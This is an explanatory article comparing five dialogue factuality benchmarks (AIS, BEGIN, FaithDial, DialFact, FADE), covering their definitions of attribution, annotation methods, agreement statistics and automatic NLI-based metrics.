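# Benchmarks for factuality in dialogue: AIS, BEGIN, FaithDial, DialFact and FADE compared

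## Dialogue based on evidence, and what counts as a factual error

In knowledge-grounded dialogue, a computer system receives a piece of evidence, typically a sentence or paragraph from an encyclopedia, and has to base its reply on it. The language models that write these replies produce fluent text whether or not anything supports it, and researchers call the unsupported content hallucination. To measure it, they have to decide what counts as support, who checks for it, and which failures get their own label. Five benchmarks released within about two years differ on these points, so the same reply can pass one and fail another. They are AIS (Attributable to Identified Sources), BEGIN (Benchmark for Evaluation of Grounded INteraction), FaithDial, DialFact and FADE (FActual Dialogue Hallucination DEtection Dataset).

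### The task

Each example has a history (the conversation so far), the evidence available to the system on the current turn, and a reply (the system's next turn). *Evaluating Attribution in Dialogue Systems* (Dziri, Rashkin and colleagues, 2021), the paper behind BEGIN, writes the history at turn n as H = (u₁, …, uₙ₋₁) and the evidence as Kₙ = (k₁, …, kⱼ). The system's reply must fit H, and some non-empty part of Kₙ must fully support it.

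Judging a reply uses the same pieces, but the reply already exists and a person or program labels it. The dialogue history still matters because a reply such as "he was 25" is unclear without knowing who "he" is.

Fitting the conversation and staying within the evidence are separate requirements. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021), which introduced AIS, gives an example in which a user asks in what era the British Invasion in music happened. The system answers by listing the bands at its forefront. The annotators passed the reply because the list came straight from the evidence, even though it does not answer the question.

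Das, Saha and Srihari (2023), in *Diving Deep into Modes of Fact Hallucinations in Dialogue Systems*, built FADE on the OpenDialKG corpus, in which pairs of crowd workers chat mainly about films, music, sport and books. The evidence comes from a knowledge graph rather than prose. A knowledge graph is a database that stores each fact as a subject, a relation and an object.

### Wizard of Wikipedia

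The other four benchmarks all draw on the Wizard of Wikipedia (WoW) corpus, though AIS and BEGIN also use other datasets. To build WoW, Dinan, Roller and colleagues (2018) paired crowd workers to chat about one of 1,365 topics, such as Gouda cheese or Arnold Schwarzenegger. One worker played the apprentice, a curious learner who wants to explore the topic in depth and keep the conversation fun. The other played the wizard, a knowledgeable partner. The researchers planned to replace the human wizard with a trained model later.

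Before each wizard turn, a search engine fetched the opening paragraphs of seven articles for each of the last two turns, plus the first ten sentences of the article on the original topic. That gave the wizard about 61 candidate sentences, which the apprentice could not see. The wizard clicked on the sentence most relevant to the reply they planned, or on a "no sentence used" option (6.2% of the time), and then typed the reply. The finished corpus holds 22,311 dialogues and 201,999 turns. Dinan and colleagues store the chosen sentence with each wizard turn, and having the evidence attached to each reply made the corpus attractive to later researchers. The evidence is also short, so annotators get through it faster. Dziri, Milton and colleagues (2022), in *On the Origin of Hallucinations in Conversational Models*, put it at 27 words on average, against 215 in a comparable corpus of conversations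 about films.

But the wizard picked that sentence because it was relevant, and it didn't have to support everything in the reply. Wizards were instructed not to parrot the text and to present it in an engaging way, and people who are trying to be engaging often talk about themselves. In one WoW exchange that Rashkin and colleagues reprint, the apprentice was born and raised in Kentucky and asks whether the wizard has ever been there. The evidence sentence gives only the state's official name and location. The wizard answers that their parents are from Kentucky and that they have visited a few times, which is a good reply in a chat but not something an encyclopedia could support.

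Most wizard replies go beyond their evidence, and about half of the unsupported ones consist of opinions, feelings and personal experience. Dziri and colleagues blame loose incentives, which let workers ignore the evidence, draw on what they already knew, or invent a persona. This was acceptable for Dinan and colleagues' purpose, but it became a defect when others started to treat the clicked sentence as the only permitted source.

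The one-sentence rule can also make part of a supported reply look unsupported. Dinan and colleagues allowed only one selection per turn for simplicity, so when a wizard combined two sentences from the same article, the dataset recorded only one of them. Eric, Chartier and colleagues (2022), who worked on the same corpus, include the assumption that each context has one relevant sentence among the "brittle" assumptions in this literature.

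### Supported by the evidence, or true

Suppose a user is planning a trip to Lake Baikal and wants to know what the lake is famous for. The evidence is one sentence: Lake Baikal, in southern Siberia, is the deepest lake in the world. Here are five possible replies.

| Reply | Compared with the evidence | Compared with the world |
|---|---|---|
| It's the deepest lake in the world. | Faithful | True |
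| It has its own species of seal. | Unsupported | True |
| It stays frozen all year round. | Unsupported | False |
| It's the second-deepest lake, after Tanganyika. | Contradicted | False |
| I swam there as a student. | Unsupported | False, if a machine wrote it |

A reply is faithful, or attributable, when the evidence supports all of it, and factual when it is true. The seal reply is factual but unfaithful, because Baikal does have its own seal but the evidence doesn't mention animals. This literature counts that reply as a hallucination even though it is true. Dziri, Rashkin and colleagues state that BEGIN's "not attributable" label applies whether or not the content is true.

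Conversely, a reply can repeat a false claim and still be faithful, but only if the evidence is wrong. If the search engine had returned a sentence placing Lake Baikal in northern Mongolia, a reply repeating it would be faithful but false. Rashkin and colleagues accept this consequence and do not judge factuality, leaving the quality of the source to a separate measurement.

*FAITHDIAL* (Dziri, Kamalloo and colleagues, 2022) has the most formal version of the idea. It defines a reply uₙ as faithful if there is a non-empty subset Γₙ of the evidence such that Γₙ ⊨ uₙ. The symbol ⊨ means semantic consequence, so the reply must be true whenever everything in Γₙ is true. Since the whole reply has to follow from the evidence, a single unsupported clause makes it unfaithful. "It's the deepest lake in the world, and it has its own species of seal" is unfaithful because the evidence doesn't support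 the second half, even though the first half matches it almost word for word.

In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) held that summaries of news articles should not be penalised for hallucinations that improve them and are factual given the article and background knowledge. Their own data weakened the case for this tolerance at the time. Annotators with access to Wikipedia and Google checked the summaries that contained unsupported material and found that over 90% of what the systems had added from outside the article was wrong. For the best system, 26.9% of summaries were faithful and only another 7.8% were unfaithful but factual.

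Even among these 2020 systems, the one pretrained on the most text added true material more often than an older design without pretraining (6.6% of its outside additions were true, against 2.2%). As models acquire more knowledge, a smaller share of their unfaithful statements will probably be false. The more durable argument for faithfulness is that it is easier to check. A rater can compare a reply with one sentence in about a minute, while checking whether the reply is true can require an open-ended search.

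*DialFact* (Gupta, Wu and colleagues, 2021) falls between the two. It treats the task as fact-checking, but a claim still counts as supported or refuted only in light of evidence, which annotators could gather from anywhere in Wikipedia. With that much evidence available, the seal reply could well be labelled as supported.

### Natural language inference

Checking a reply against evidence resembles natural language inference (NLI), an older task in which one reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides how they relate. The relation is entailment if the premise makes the hypothesis true, contradiction if the premise makes it false, and neutral if the premise does neither.

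Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015), in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, turned this into training data. They showed crowd workers a photo caption without the photo and had them write three new captions: one definitely true, one that might be true and one definitely false. For a caption about two dogs running through a field, the examples in the instructions were animals being outdoors (true), puppies chasing a stick (possible) and pets sitting on a couch (false). The resulting corpus has 570,152 labelled pairs, enough to train neural networks.

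An NLI classifier can check faithfulness by taking the evidence as the premise and the reply as the hypothesis. It should label the first Baikal reply as entailment, the statement about the seal as neutral and the claim about Tanganyika as contradiction. This method needs no reference answer, and data for training NLI classifiers already existed.

NLI also did better than the alternatives when Maynez and colleagues compared several automatic scores with human judgements of faithfulness. They used Spearman's correlation, which is 1 when two rankings match and 0 when they are unrelated. NLI's entailment score reached 0.431, compared with 0.197 for ROUGE-1, which counts shared words, and 0.044 for a method based on generating and answering questions. A correlation of 0.431 is still too low for NLI to replace human raters.

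Maynez and colleagues point out that the score is easy to game, since a document always entails its own first sentence. A dialogue system could game it by reciting its evidence whatever the user has just said. Background knowledge is another problem. Bowman and colleagues told their workers to use the caption and what they knew about the world, whereas Rashkin and colleagues told AIS raters to assume nothing beyond the text. A classifier trained on the labels from Bowman and colleagues may therefore be too generous by the AIS standard.

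Researchers also differ in how they map the NLI label "neutral" to a benchmark's labels. Gupta and colleagues map it to "not enough information" (NEI), DialFact's label for a claim that the evidence neither supports nor refutes, which is a natural fit. When Dziri and colleagues tested NLI classifiers on BEGIN, they mapped neutral to "generic", their label for vague replies such as "I don't know about that". Under that mapping, a classifier that correctly labels the seal reply neutral is marked wrong, because BEGIN's definitions make the reply unattributable.

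### Agreement and accuracy

Human annotators disagree, so their labels are usually combined by majority vote. Dziri, Rashkin and colleagues gave each BEGIN reply to three annotators and discarded replies that received three different labels. Rashkin and colleagues used five annotators per reply. The majority label doesn't show how close the vote was. In one of the AIS examples, the reply names Ann Veneman in full while the source has only "she" and "Veneman", and three of five annotators did not accept that as support. The reply is labelled not attributable, as it would have been if all five had rejected it.

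Krippendorff's alpha measures how much better than chance the annotators agree. The formula is α = 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ, where Dₒ is the observed disagreement and Dₑ is the disagreement expected if the same labels were assigned to replies at random. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance gives 0. If two raters each mark 90 of 100 replies as unsupported, random labelling in those proportions would produce about 82 agreements, so raters who agree on 82 replies have an alpha of roughly zero.

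The AIS ratings of WoW replies show the same effect. Pairs of annotators agreed 93% of the time on whether a reply was understandable and 88% of the time on whether the source supported it, but alpha was lower for the first question (0.60) than for the second (0.79). Nearly all the replies were understandable, so it was easy to agree on the first question. Authors' descriptions of alpha values are not a reliable guide, since Dziri, Rashkin and colleagues call 0.7 high and Gupta and colleagues call 0.68 moderate.

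Fleiss' kappa, which also corrects for chance agreement, was 0.77 for contradiction, 0.72 for entailment and 0.60 for neutral in the data of Bowman and colleagues. People agreed least on neutral, the category that includes true but unsupported replies.

The simplest score for an automatic checker is accuracy, the share of labels it gets right. Accuracy overstates how well a checker works when one label is much more common than the others. About 70% of BEGIN's replies are unattributable, so a program that always returned "not attributable" would be about 70% accurate, even though it couldn't tell the two kinds of reply apart.

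F1 is harder than accuracy to inflate by overusing one label. For a given label, precision is the share of the checker's uses of that label that are correct, recall is the share of true cases that it finds, and F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). Macro-averaged F1 is the plain mean over all labels, however rare. The constant program scores about 0.82 on its one label and zero on the other two, for a macro F1 of about 0.27. Accuracy and macro F1 can also differ when the labels are balanced, as they are in DialFact's test set. One NLI model there had an accuracy of 43.3% and a macro F1 of 35.4%, which suggests that it overused some labels and neglected others.

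### Three things called a benchmark

The five benchmarks are of three kinds. AIS gives trained annotators a definition and instructions for rating the output of any system. BEGIN and DialFact test automatic checkers on labelled replies and have no training portion. FaithDial and FADE are datasets for both training and testing, FaithDial chiefly for systems that write replies and FADE for systems that detect hallucinations in them. A percentage from AIS raters therefore describes the system that wrote the replies, while a percentage on BEGIN describes the metric being tested.

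## AIS: asking whether a reply can be attributed to its source

Rashkin and colleagues designed AIS as a common standard because earlier studies of hallucination asked annotators differently worded questions and didn't publish detailed instructions. They tried it on dialogue, news summaries and descriptions of tables. Later researchers have used the resulting ratings as a benchmark. For example, *VISTA* (Lewis, Perrault and colleagues, 2025) uses 500 of the rated dialogue replies to test automatic checkers.

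### The definition

Rashkin and colleagues develop the definition using a short conversation. A user asks what George Harrison's first solo album was, and the system answers that it was "Wonderwall Music", released in November 1968. The user then asks how old he was at the time, and the system replies, "he was 25 years old".

The definition of AIS starts with standalone propositions, which are declarative sentences that a reader can interpret without a surrounding conversation, given the time t at which someone says them. "George Harrison was 25 years old when his album 'Wonderwall Music' was released" qualifies. "George Harrison died over 15 years ago" also qualifies, because t determines what "ago" means. "He was 25 years old" does not qualify, and neither does "George Harrison was 25 years old", because it leaves open which point in his life it describes.

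Let K be a body of sources, such as Wikipedia, and let P be the parts of K that the system offers as evidence. A standalone proposition s is attributable to P if a generic hearer would, with a chosen level of confidence, affirm the sentence "According to P, s". Suppose P is a Wikipedia paragraph that gives Harrison's date of birth (25 February 1943) and the month of the album's release. The paragraph doesn't include his age, but the hearer can work it out from these dates and so accepts the proposition.

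It is hard to say how much reasoning of this kind a hearer may do. In another of Rashkin and colleagues' examples, the source lists the running times of three films as 178, 179 and 201 minutes, and the proposition is that the "Lord of the Rings" trilogy is 558 minutes long. The sum is right, but a hearer can accept the proposition only if they already know that those three films make up the trilogy.

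Most replies in a conversation are not standalone propositions, so the definition uses a reply's explicature, a version of the reply whose meaning is clear without the history. Formally, the context is a pair c = (cₗ, t), where cₗ is the history. E(c, x) is the set of sentences that have the same truth conditions as x in c, but that a reader can interpret with an empty history. For example, the explicature of "he was 25 years old" is the long sentence about Harrison and "Wonderwall Music". The fragment "25 years old" has the same explicature, so it can be attributable too.

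A reply whose truth conditions are unclear is uninterpretable, so E(c, x) = NULL. "The band was The Beatles" gets NULL in this conversation because nobody has mentioned a band. "It was 25" gets NULL because English speakers don't refer to a person as "it".

With these pieces in place, a sentence s in context c is AIS if it meets four conditions:

1. The system provides parts P of some body of sources K along with s.
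2. The sentence is interpretable in context, so E(c, s) ≠ NULL.
3. The explicature E(c, s) is a standalone proposition.
4. A generic hearer would affirm "According to P, E(c, s)" at time t.

Questions can never be AIS, because a question's explicature (its meaning in context) is not a standalone proposition. "Have you heard that album?" is clear in context but makes no claim to affirm. This makes AIS awkward to apply to dialogue, where a system may state a fact and then ask the user a question. Rashkin and colleagues suggest that later work might ignore the question or check what it presupposes. They also leave open how to score systems that mix information with entertainment. The definition of AIS doesn't cover truth, the quality of the source or relevance to the user's question. The dialogue history helps a hearer interpret the reply but doesn't count as evidence for it.

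### How raters apply it

Raters answer two yes-or-no questions about each reply and never see the formulas. They first see only the conversation and decide whether they can interpret everything in the reply. If they can, the interface shows them the source, and they decide whether it fully supports everything in the reply.

The source is hidden from raters at first because people habitually resolve ambiguities in what others say, and a rater who could see the source would use it to do the same for the system's reply. In one example from the instructions, a user asks how many NBA championships Michael Jordan won, and the system answers that "it is the best team in the NBA". A rater who had just read a passage about the Chicago Bulls might take "it" to mean the Bulls without noticing that the reply never named the team.

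The attribution question is strict. In another example, the source gives 1904 as the year the New York subway opened. A reply with that year passes, but "late 1904" fails, even though the subway opened that October. Raters judge the entire reply, so one unsupported span fails all of it. This label is simple to collect, but it treats a reply with one wrong detail the same as one that is entirely invented.

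Raters can also flag and skip an item, for instance when the text is garbled, or when the source requires expert knowledge or is too vague. One passage says "the event" is at a resort in the Bahamas but never identifies the event, so raters cannot tell whether it is the golf tournament the user asked about.

Nine full-time annotators in Hyderabad, India, rated the replies, and five of them judged each one. None had a background in linguistics. During a pilot they wrote a justification for every answer, and Rashkin and colleagues used these to find common mistakes and revise the instructions. The annotators spent an average of 375 seconds on each dialogue item in the pilot, 137 seconds when the main work started and 73 seconds by the end.

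### What the dialogue studies found

One of the two dialogue studies used QReCC, a collection of conversations in which a user asks a series of connected questions. The systems were versions of T5, a Google language model. All of them received the conversation so far, and most also received a passage containing the answer. The other study used Wizard of Wikipedia, with a single Wikipedia sentence as the source. To avoid small talk, Rashkin and colleagues kept only turns where the user's last message contained a question mark. They sampled 200 replies per system in both studies and rated the datasets' own human-written replies the same way.

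All these systems date from 2021 or earlier, so their results are now useful mainly for showing how the measure behaves. The last column of the table is the product of the two before it.

| System | Interpretable (%) | Attributable, among interpretable replies (%) | Attributable, among all unflagged replies (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **QReCC** | | | |
| T5-small, not fine-tuned, with passage | 43.0 | 82.6 | 36 |
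| T5-small, fine-tuned, without passage | 57.8 | 25.2 | 15 |
| T5-small, fine-tuned, with passage | 99.0 | 87.9 | 87 |
| Reference replies | 99.0 | 87.8 | 87 |
| **Wizard of Wikipedia** | | | |
| Original Wizard of Wikipedia system | 84.4 | 19.8 | 17 |
| T5, fine-tuned | 98.4 | 39.8 | 39 |
| Dodeca, trained on many dialogue tasks | 100.0 | 60.1 | 60 |
| T5 with controls for faithfulness | 99.5 | 92.4 | 92 |
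| Human reference replies | 100.0 | 15.6 | 16 |

Rashkin and colleagues included the T5 without a passage as a sanity check, since a system answering from memory should rarely match a passage it hasn't read. Its attribution score was 25.2%, against 87.9% for the same model with the passage. Some of its failed replies repeated earlier turns. When a user asked which album the Verve had released besides "A Northern Soul", the model repeated part of the system's first answer in that conversation. All five raters marked the reply unattributable because the passage they were given didn't support it.

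The published attribution scores are easy to misread because they leave out every reply that raters found uninterpretable, such as "ginger" in response to a user who asked how the members of the Wildhearts had met. T5-small without fine-tuning on QReCC scores 82.6%, close to the fine-tuned version's 87.9%. But raters could interpret only 86 of the 200 replies from the model without fine-tuning, and 71 of those were attributable, which is about 36% of all its replies. For the fine-tuned model, 99.0% of replies were interpretable and 87.9% of those were attributable, or about 87% of the total. The gap between the two models is therefore about fifty percentage points when all replies are counted, compared with about five in the published scores.

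On Wizard of Wikipedia, the human replies scored lower than those of any system because their writers often talked about themselves. A system that imitated them perfectly would score about 16%. The controlled T5 reached 92.4% because its developers used control tags and resampling to favour replies that followed from the evidence, reused its words and avoided the first person.

Human replies did much better on QReCC (87.8%), and some of the failures there were small. One reference reply dates the musical "Carousel" to 1945, but the passage mentions the musical without giving the year.

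Even the controlled T5's replies sometimes failed the first question. When a user asked about a good age to have children, it answered that a good parent "may be referred to as a 'good parent'", and raters marked the reply uninterpretable.

### Where raters and experts disagree

The raters were consistent with one another, with a Krippendorff's alpha for attribution of 0.76 on QReCC and 0.79 on Wizard of Wikipedia. To check whether they were also applying the definition as intended, two of the paper's authors rated 50 QReCC replies separately and then discussed them until they agreed. Alpha between the raters and this expert consensus was only 0.54. In this small sample, the raters were more lenient than the experts, and most of the disputed replies involved names.

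In one of them, the system's reply is that John Mayer created the Back to You fund in 2002. In the passage, the fund's creator is just "mayer", and his full name appears only in a remark about "john mayer items" at a charity auction. In another, the reply is about John Adams reading law under James Putnam, but he is just "adams" in the passage, and his first name appears only in a portrait caption that has run into the text. The raters accepted both replies, but the experts rejected them. Someone who already knows who the two men are will probably supply the first name without noticing.

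The raters weren't always lenient. They narrowly rejected the reply about Ann Veneman over much the same problem. The label for replies like these depends on who rates them. Rashkin and colleagues concluded that the instructions need a rule on whether a surname is enough to identify someone.

An internal audit was much more favorable. A lead on the annotation team checked about 4% of the dialogue ratings and judged 99% of those to be of good quality. The audit probably shows that raters followed the instructions as their own team understood them, which differed slightly from the authors' understanding.

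### Automatic versions of AIS

Five trained raters per reply is too expensive for everyday development, so researchers soon handed the attribution question to NLI classifiers. Gao, Dai and colleagues (2022), in *RARR*, needed a score for a system that takes a finished text, searches the web for evidence and edits the text to fit. They rated each sentence separately and averaged the results, so one unsupported sentence in a reply of four costs a quarter of the score instead of all of it. Their automatic version, auto-AIS, is

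Attr(y, A) = average over sentences s in y of [ maximum over snippets e in A of NLI(e, s) ]

where y is the text, A is the set of evidence snippets and NLI(e, s) is the classifier's probability that e entails s. Before scoring, a program rewrites each sentence so that it makes sense alone, which amounts to an automatic explicature. The formula compares a sentence with one snippet at a time. If half of a sentence rests on one snippet and half on another, it can score badly even though the AIS definition lets several pieces of evidence support a statement together.

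Gao and colleagues compared auto-AIS with human ratings on QReCC replies that three systems had edited. The automatic and human scores were close for EFEC, an older fact-correction system (47.4 and 48.7), and for RARR (29.4 and 28.3). For the revision step built into Google's dialogue model LaMDA, the automatic score was 36.2 and the human score was 27.1. LaMDA was therefore about seven points ahead of RARR on auto-AIS, although human raters found them about level.

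Bohnet, Tran and colleagues (2022), in *Attributed Question Answering*, ran a larger comparison of systems that answer a question and point to a supporting paragraph. Five people rated each answer using the two AIS questions, for 1,000 answers per system. An answer counted as attributable only if it passed both questions, and the score was the share of all answers that did. This avoids the problem with the QReCC figures, but it also means that scores from the two papers are not comparable.

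Across systems, the automatic and human scores had a correlation of 0.96, where 1 is a perfect linear match. For individual answers, the correlation was much lower. Systems that also used the classifier to choose their supporting paragraph got lower human scores than the general trend predicted. Bohnet and colleagues recommend the metric, which they call AutoAIS, for comparing systems during development but not for judging single answers. In *ExpertQA* (2023), subject experts agreed with most of what AutoAIS accepted, but it missed much that they considered attributable.

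The usual classifier for AutoAIS is TRUE, an 11-billion-parameter T5 model trained on NLI data. *Attribute First, then Generate* (2024) reports that TRUE matched human judgements better than TrueTeacher, a newer model meant to improve on it. *LAQuer* (2025) still uses TRUE, while *GenerationPrograms* (2025) switches to OpenAI's GPT-4o for sources too long for TRUE.

Success on short answers may not carry over to other kinds of text. Ding, Nannapaneni and De la Cruz Weinstein (2026), in *Do LLM Attribution Metrics Transfer?*, tested eight automatic scorers on four sets of human attribution labels. They measured AUROC, the probability that a scorer ranks a randomly chosen supported statement above a randomly chosen unsupported one, so 0.5 is chance. One general NLI model was the best of the eight on short answers, at 0.90, but fell to 0.53 on a set of long ones. None of the eight stayed close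 to the best on all four sets. The model that scored 0.53 was not TRUE, and another NLI model scored 0.72 on the same long answers, so the result doesn't count against NLI as a whole. Still, a correlation of 0.96 on one task is a poor reason to skip validation on another. A language-model judge, Claude Opus 4.8, varied less, scoring from 0.73 to 0.92, at about a hundred times the cost.

### How others have used the definition

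Dziri and colleagues reused the AIS definition for BEGIN's labels, and researchers have since used its "according to" test with language-model judges. In *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*, Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues (2025) compared GPT-4o with human judges at TREC, an annual evaluation of search systems run by the US standards institute NIST. The systems wrote long answers with a citation for each sentence. The prompt for GPT-4o suggests putting "according to the citation" in front of the sentence being judged, and repeats, almost word for word, the AIS instructions' warning that fluent text can hide slight inaccuracies.

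Thakur and colleagues replaced the yes-or-no answer with three levels of support: full, partial and none. GPT-4o and the human judges chose the same level for 56% of 6,742 sentences. GPT-4o found no support less often than the humans did, in 18% of sentences against 35%. When the human judges could see GPT-4o's label before choosing their own, agreement rose to 72%, though some of the rise may come from judges deferring to the label.

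An independent person then re-rated 537 disputed cases. For those from the blind condition, this person agreed with GPT-4o 51% of the time and with the original human judge 31%. Human judges made some of their errors by overlooking supporting text in the middle or at the end of a passage. Thakur and colleagues take this as evidence that language models can be a reliable alternative to human judges. The following year's track kept the sentence-by-sentence support check for its more than 150 submissions (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026, *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track*).

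The TREC procedure leaves out the interpretability stage. Judges see a sentence and its cited passage together, without the rest of the answer. One sentence about Taylor Swift begins "This relationship inspired her song", and a judge can learn which relationship it means only from the passage. Rashkin and colleagues hid the source to prevent this kind of help.

Other researchers have automated the interpretability stage instead. *WildClaims* (2025) describes a method for turning statements from real chatbot conversations into self-contained claims using the conversation history, so that "It was released in 2010" becomes a claim about the first iPad. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) includes a prompt that instructs the model to return "Cannot be decontextualized" when a group of readers would probably not agree on what a sentence means. This output is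 close to the NULL in the AIS definition.

Other work provides detail that a single yes-or-no rating leaves out. For *On Synthesizing Data for Context Attribution in Question Answering* (2025), annotators labelled whether each sentence of the source supports the answer, because attribution to a whole document is of little use to a reader. *SEVA* (2026) presents a checker that compares a claim with its source part by part. Given a claim about 500 participants from 12 countries and a source that mentions 500 volunteers from 8 nations, it matches the number of people, marks the number of countries as a mismatch and returns "Not Attributable". The verdict is as strict as a human AIS rating, but a developer can see which part of the claim caused it.

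None of these methods can establish that a system used the source it cites. *The Attribution-Compression Frontier in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) makes this point about its own NLI-based scores, and it applies equally to human ratings. In the QReCC study, raters found about 15% of the replies from the T5-small model that was given no passage both interpretable and attributable, although the model had never seen the supporting text.

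## BEGIN: testing the metrics that detect unsupported replies

An automatic metric such as AutoAIS is useful only if its scores agree with people's judgments, and checking this requires replies that people have already labelled. BEGIN provides such replies. Dziri and colleagues collected them from several dialogue systems, had people label each one, and compared the labels with the scores of eight metrics. The dialogue systems were used only as a source of realistic mistakes.

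### Building the benchmark

Dziri and colleagues trained each of four systems on three corpora. GPT-2 is a general-purpose language model from OpenAI, and T5 is the Google model from the AIS studies. DoHA reads the evidence and the history through separate attention mechanisms, the parts of a neural network that weigh how much each input word matters for the next output word. CTRL-Dialog uses control tokens to steer it towards objective replies based on the evidence, much like the controlled T5 in the AIS study.

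The three corpora are Wizard of Wikipedia (WoW), CMU-DoG and TopicalChat. In CMU-DoG, people discuss films, and the evidence comes from Wikipedia articles about those films. In TopicalChat, the evidence comes from Wikipedia, the Washington Post and "fun facts" on Reddit. WoW pairs a knowledgeable wizard with an apprentice, but in the other two corpora both speakers can be the knowledgeable partner.

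Like WoW, the other two corpora contain many unsupported human replies. In *On the Origin of Hallucinations in Conversational Models*, Dziri and colleagues report that two linguists read 200 human replies from each corpus and judged 62.0% in WoW, 66.5% in CMU-DoG and 63.9% in TopicalChat to be at least partly unsupported. Most of these replies in WoW mixed supported and unsupported material, while nearly all of those in CMU-DoG were entirely unsupported.

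The linguists also read replies from three of the four kinds of system, and most of these systems did worse than the humans they had learned from. About 80% of GPT-2's replies were at least partly unsupported on every corpus. The exception was the system with control tokens, which had 36.0% of its replies on WoW at least partly unsupported. But another 42.0% of its WoW replies were supported and didn't fit the conversation, mostly because the system had copied large chunks of the evidence.

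Each of BEGIN's 12,288 replies carries the majority label of its three annotators, whose alpha was 0.7. There are three labels:

- **Fully attributable** (23.5% of replies): the evidence supports everything in the reply, in the sense that AIS defines.
- **Generic** (6.4%): the reply is too vague to convey information.
- **Not attributable** (70.1%): the evidence fails to support at least part of the reply.

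BEGIN has a separate label for generic replies such as "Sounds good", which make no claim to check against the evidence. With only two labels, a system that gave nothing but such replies might look perfectly faithful.

The "not attributable" label covers replies that add unsupported material, contradict the evidence or are off topic. Dziri and colleagues tried to label these separately in a pilot, but found the boundaries too hard to define and annotate. For example, "It's the second-deepest lake, after Tanganyika" contradicts the evidence about Lake Baikal's depth, but it also brings in a lake that the evidence never mentions. Because the three types share one label, nobody can use BEGIN's labels to find out whether a metric catches contradictions more reliably than additions.

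### Three sets of labels under one name

The BEGIN paper first appeared in April 2021, with a smaller dataset and with "groundedness" in its title where the current one has "attribution". According to *TRUE* (2022), the study that gave the AutoAIS classifier its name, the replies came from two systems trained only on WoW, and annotators labelled each sentence separately. The labels were those of NLI, with neutral split into hallucination, off-topic and generic. The final version, with three labels and three corpora, dates from June 2022.

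Later papers use both versions of BEGIN. *TRUE*, which combines 11 datasets to compare metrics, includes 836 BEGIN items from the first release and counts entailed sentences as consistent and all others as inconsistent. Papers that take their data from *TRUE*, such as *WeCheck* (2022) and *Schroedinger's Threshold* (2024), therefore use the old data, although *Schroedinger's Threshold* cites the 2022 BEGIN paper. *AttributionBench* (Li, Yue and colleagues, 2024) and *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics* (Kulkarni, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) use the final version, which Lewis and colleagues also cite for VISTA.

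Another set of five labels is called the "BEGIN taxonomy": entailment, hallucination, partial hallucination, generic and uncooperative. It comes from the linguists' study of the three corpora, but in *FaithDial* Dziri and colleagues reuse it and credit it to the BEGIN paper. An uncooperative reply follows from the evidence but doesn't fit the conversation. Under BEGIN's own labels, it would be fully attributable, while a partial hallucination would be not attributable.

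| | Replies | Labels | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| First release, 2021 | Sentences from two systems trained on WoW | Entailment, contradiction, hallucination, off-topic, generic | *TRUE*, *WeCheck*, *Schroedinger's Threshold* |
| Final version, 2022 | Replies from four systems trained on WoW, CMU-DoG and TopicalChat | Fully attributable, generic, not attributable | Li and colleagues, Kulkarni and colleagues, Lewis and colleagues |
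| "BEGIN taxonomy", 2022 | Human and system replies from the same three corpora | Entailment, hallucination, partial hallucination, generic, uncooperative | *On the Origin of Hallucinations*, *FaithDial* |

Results depend on the version of BEGIN used. On the first release, *TRUE* reports an AUROC of 0.864 for a simple count of shared words, compared with 0.826 for a large NLI model. BEGIN was the only one of the 11 datasets on which word counting scored above 0.80. Averaged over nine of them, the NLI model scored 0.815 and word counting 0.638. *TRUE* attributes the BEGIN result to an unusually large difference between supported and unsupported texts in how many words they share with the evidence. Testing on this dataset alone would therefore make word counting look like the better method.

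### How the metrics work

The simplest metrics, BLEU, ROUGE and F1, measure how much the reply's words or phrases overlap with the evidence. F1 combines precision, the share of the reply's words that occur in the evidence, with recall, the share of the evidence's words that occur in the reply.

Semantic similarity metrics are meant to give credit for paraphrase. BERTScore converts each word into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning in context and compares these lists, so a synonym can count as a near match. BLEURT is a model trained on human ratings of text. BARTScore uses the probability that the language model BART assigns to the text.

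Q², which Honovich, Choshen and colleagues (2021), in *Q²*, designed for knowledge-grounded dialogue, turns the reply into a quiz:

1. A program marks the names and noun phrases in the reply.
2. A language model writes a question for each marked phrase, with that phrase as the answer. For "coffee" in the reply "coffee is very acidic", the question is "What is very acidic?"
3. A second model answers the question from the reply itself. If it doesn't return the original phrase, the program discards the question.
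4. The same model answers the question from the evidence, or reports that the evidence has no answer.
5. The program compares the two answers. Identical answers score 1 and a missing answer scores 0. For other pairs, an NLI classifier decides whether the evidence's answer entails the reply's. Entailment scores 1, contradiction scores 0 and neutral scores the word overlap between the answers.
6. The score for the reply is the average over all its questions.

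The NLI classifier in the fifth step handles pairs such as "LA" and "Los Angeles", which share no words. If no questions remain, Q² runs the classifier on the whole reply instead. Three of the Q² paper's authors labelled a set of WoW replies, and Q² was right on 77.3% of them, against 65.3% for the NLI classifier alone.

Two of these design choices fit badly with BEGIN's labels. Averaging lets a reply with one wrong detail keep a high score, whereas BEGIN labels a reply unattributable if even one detail is unsupported. In an example from *TRUE*, a news article reports claims that a French politician's wife was paid for fake work, and the summary changes these to claims that she worked illegally. Most of the questions have the same answer in both texts, so the summary gets a high score.

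Honovich and colleagues also have Q² discard questions with "I" or "you" as the subject, or with "my" or "your" in them, because they regard personal remarks as outside the scope of factual consistency. If a system says that Baikal is the deepest lake in the world and that it swam there as a student, Q² may check only the claim about depth, even though the claim about swimming makes the reply unattributable.

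The remaining metrics are NLI-style classifiers, which Dziri and colleagues trained on several datasets. MNLI is a general NLI dataset, and Aug-WoW is a fact-checking dataset derived from WoW. DNLI consists of sentences from conversations between people playing assigned characters, and it uses a loose definition of contradiction. For example, "I'm a manager" contradicts "I'm a doctor" in DNLI because the same character probably wouldn't say both.

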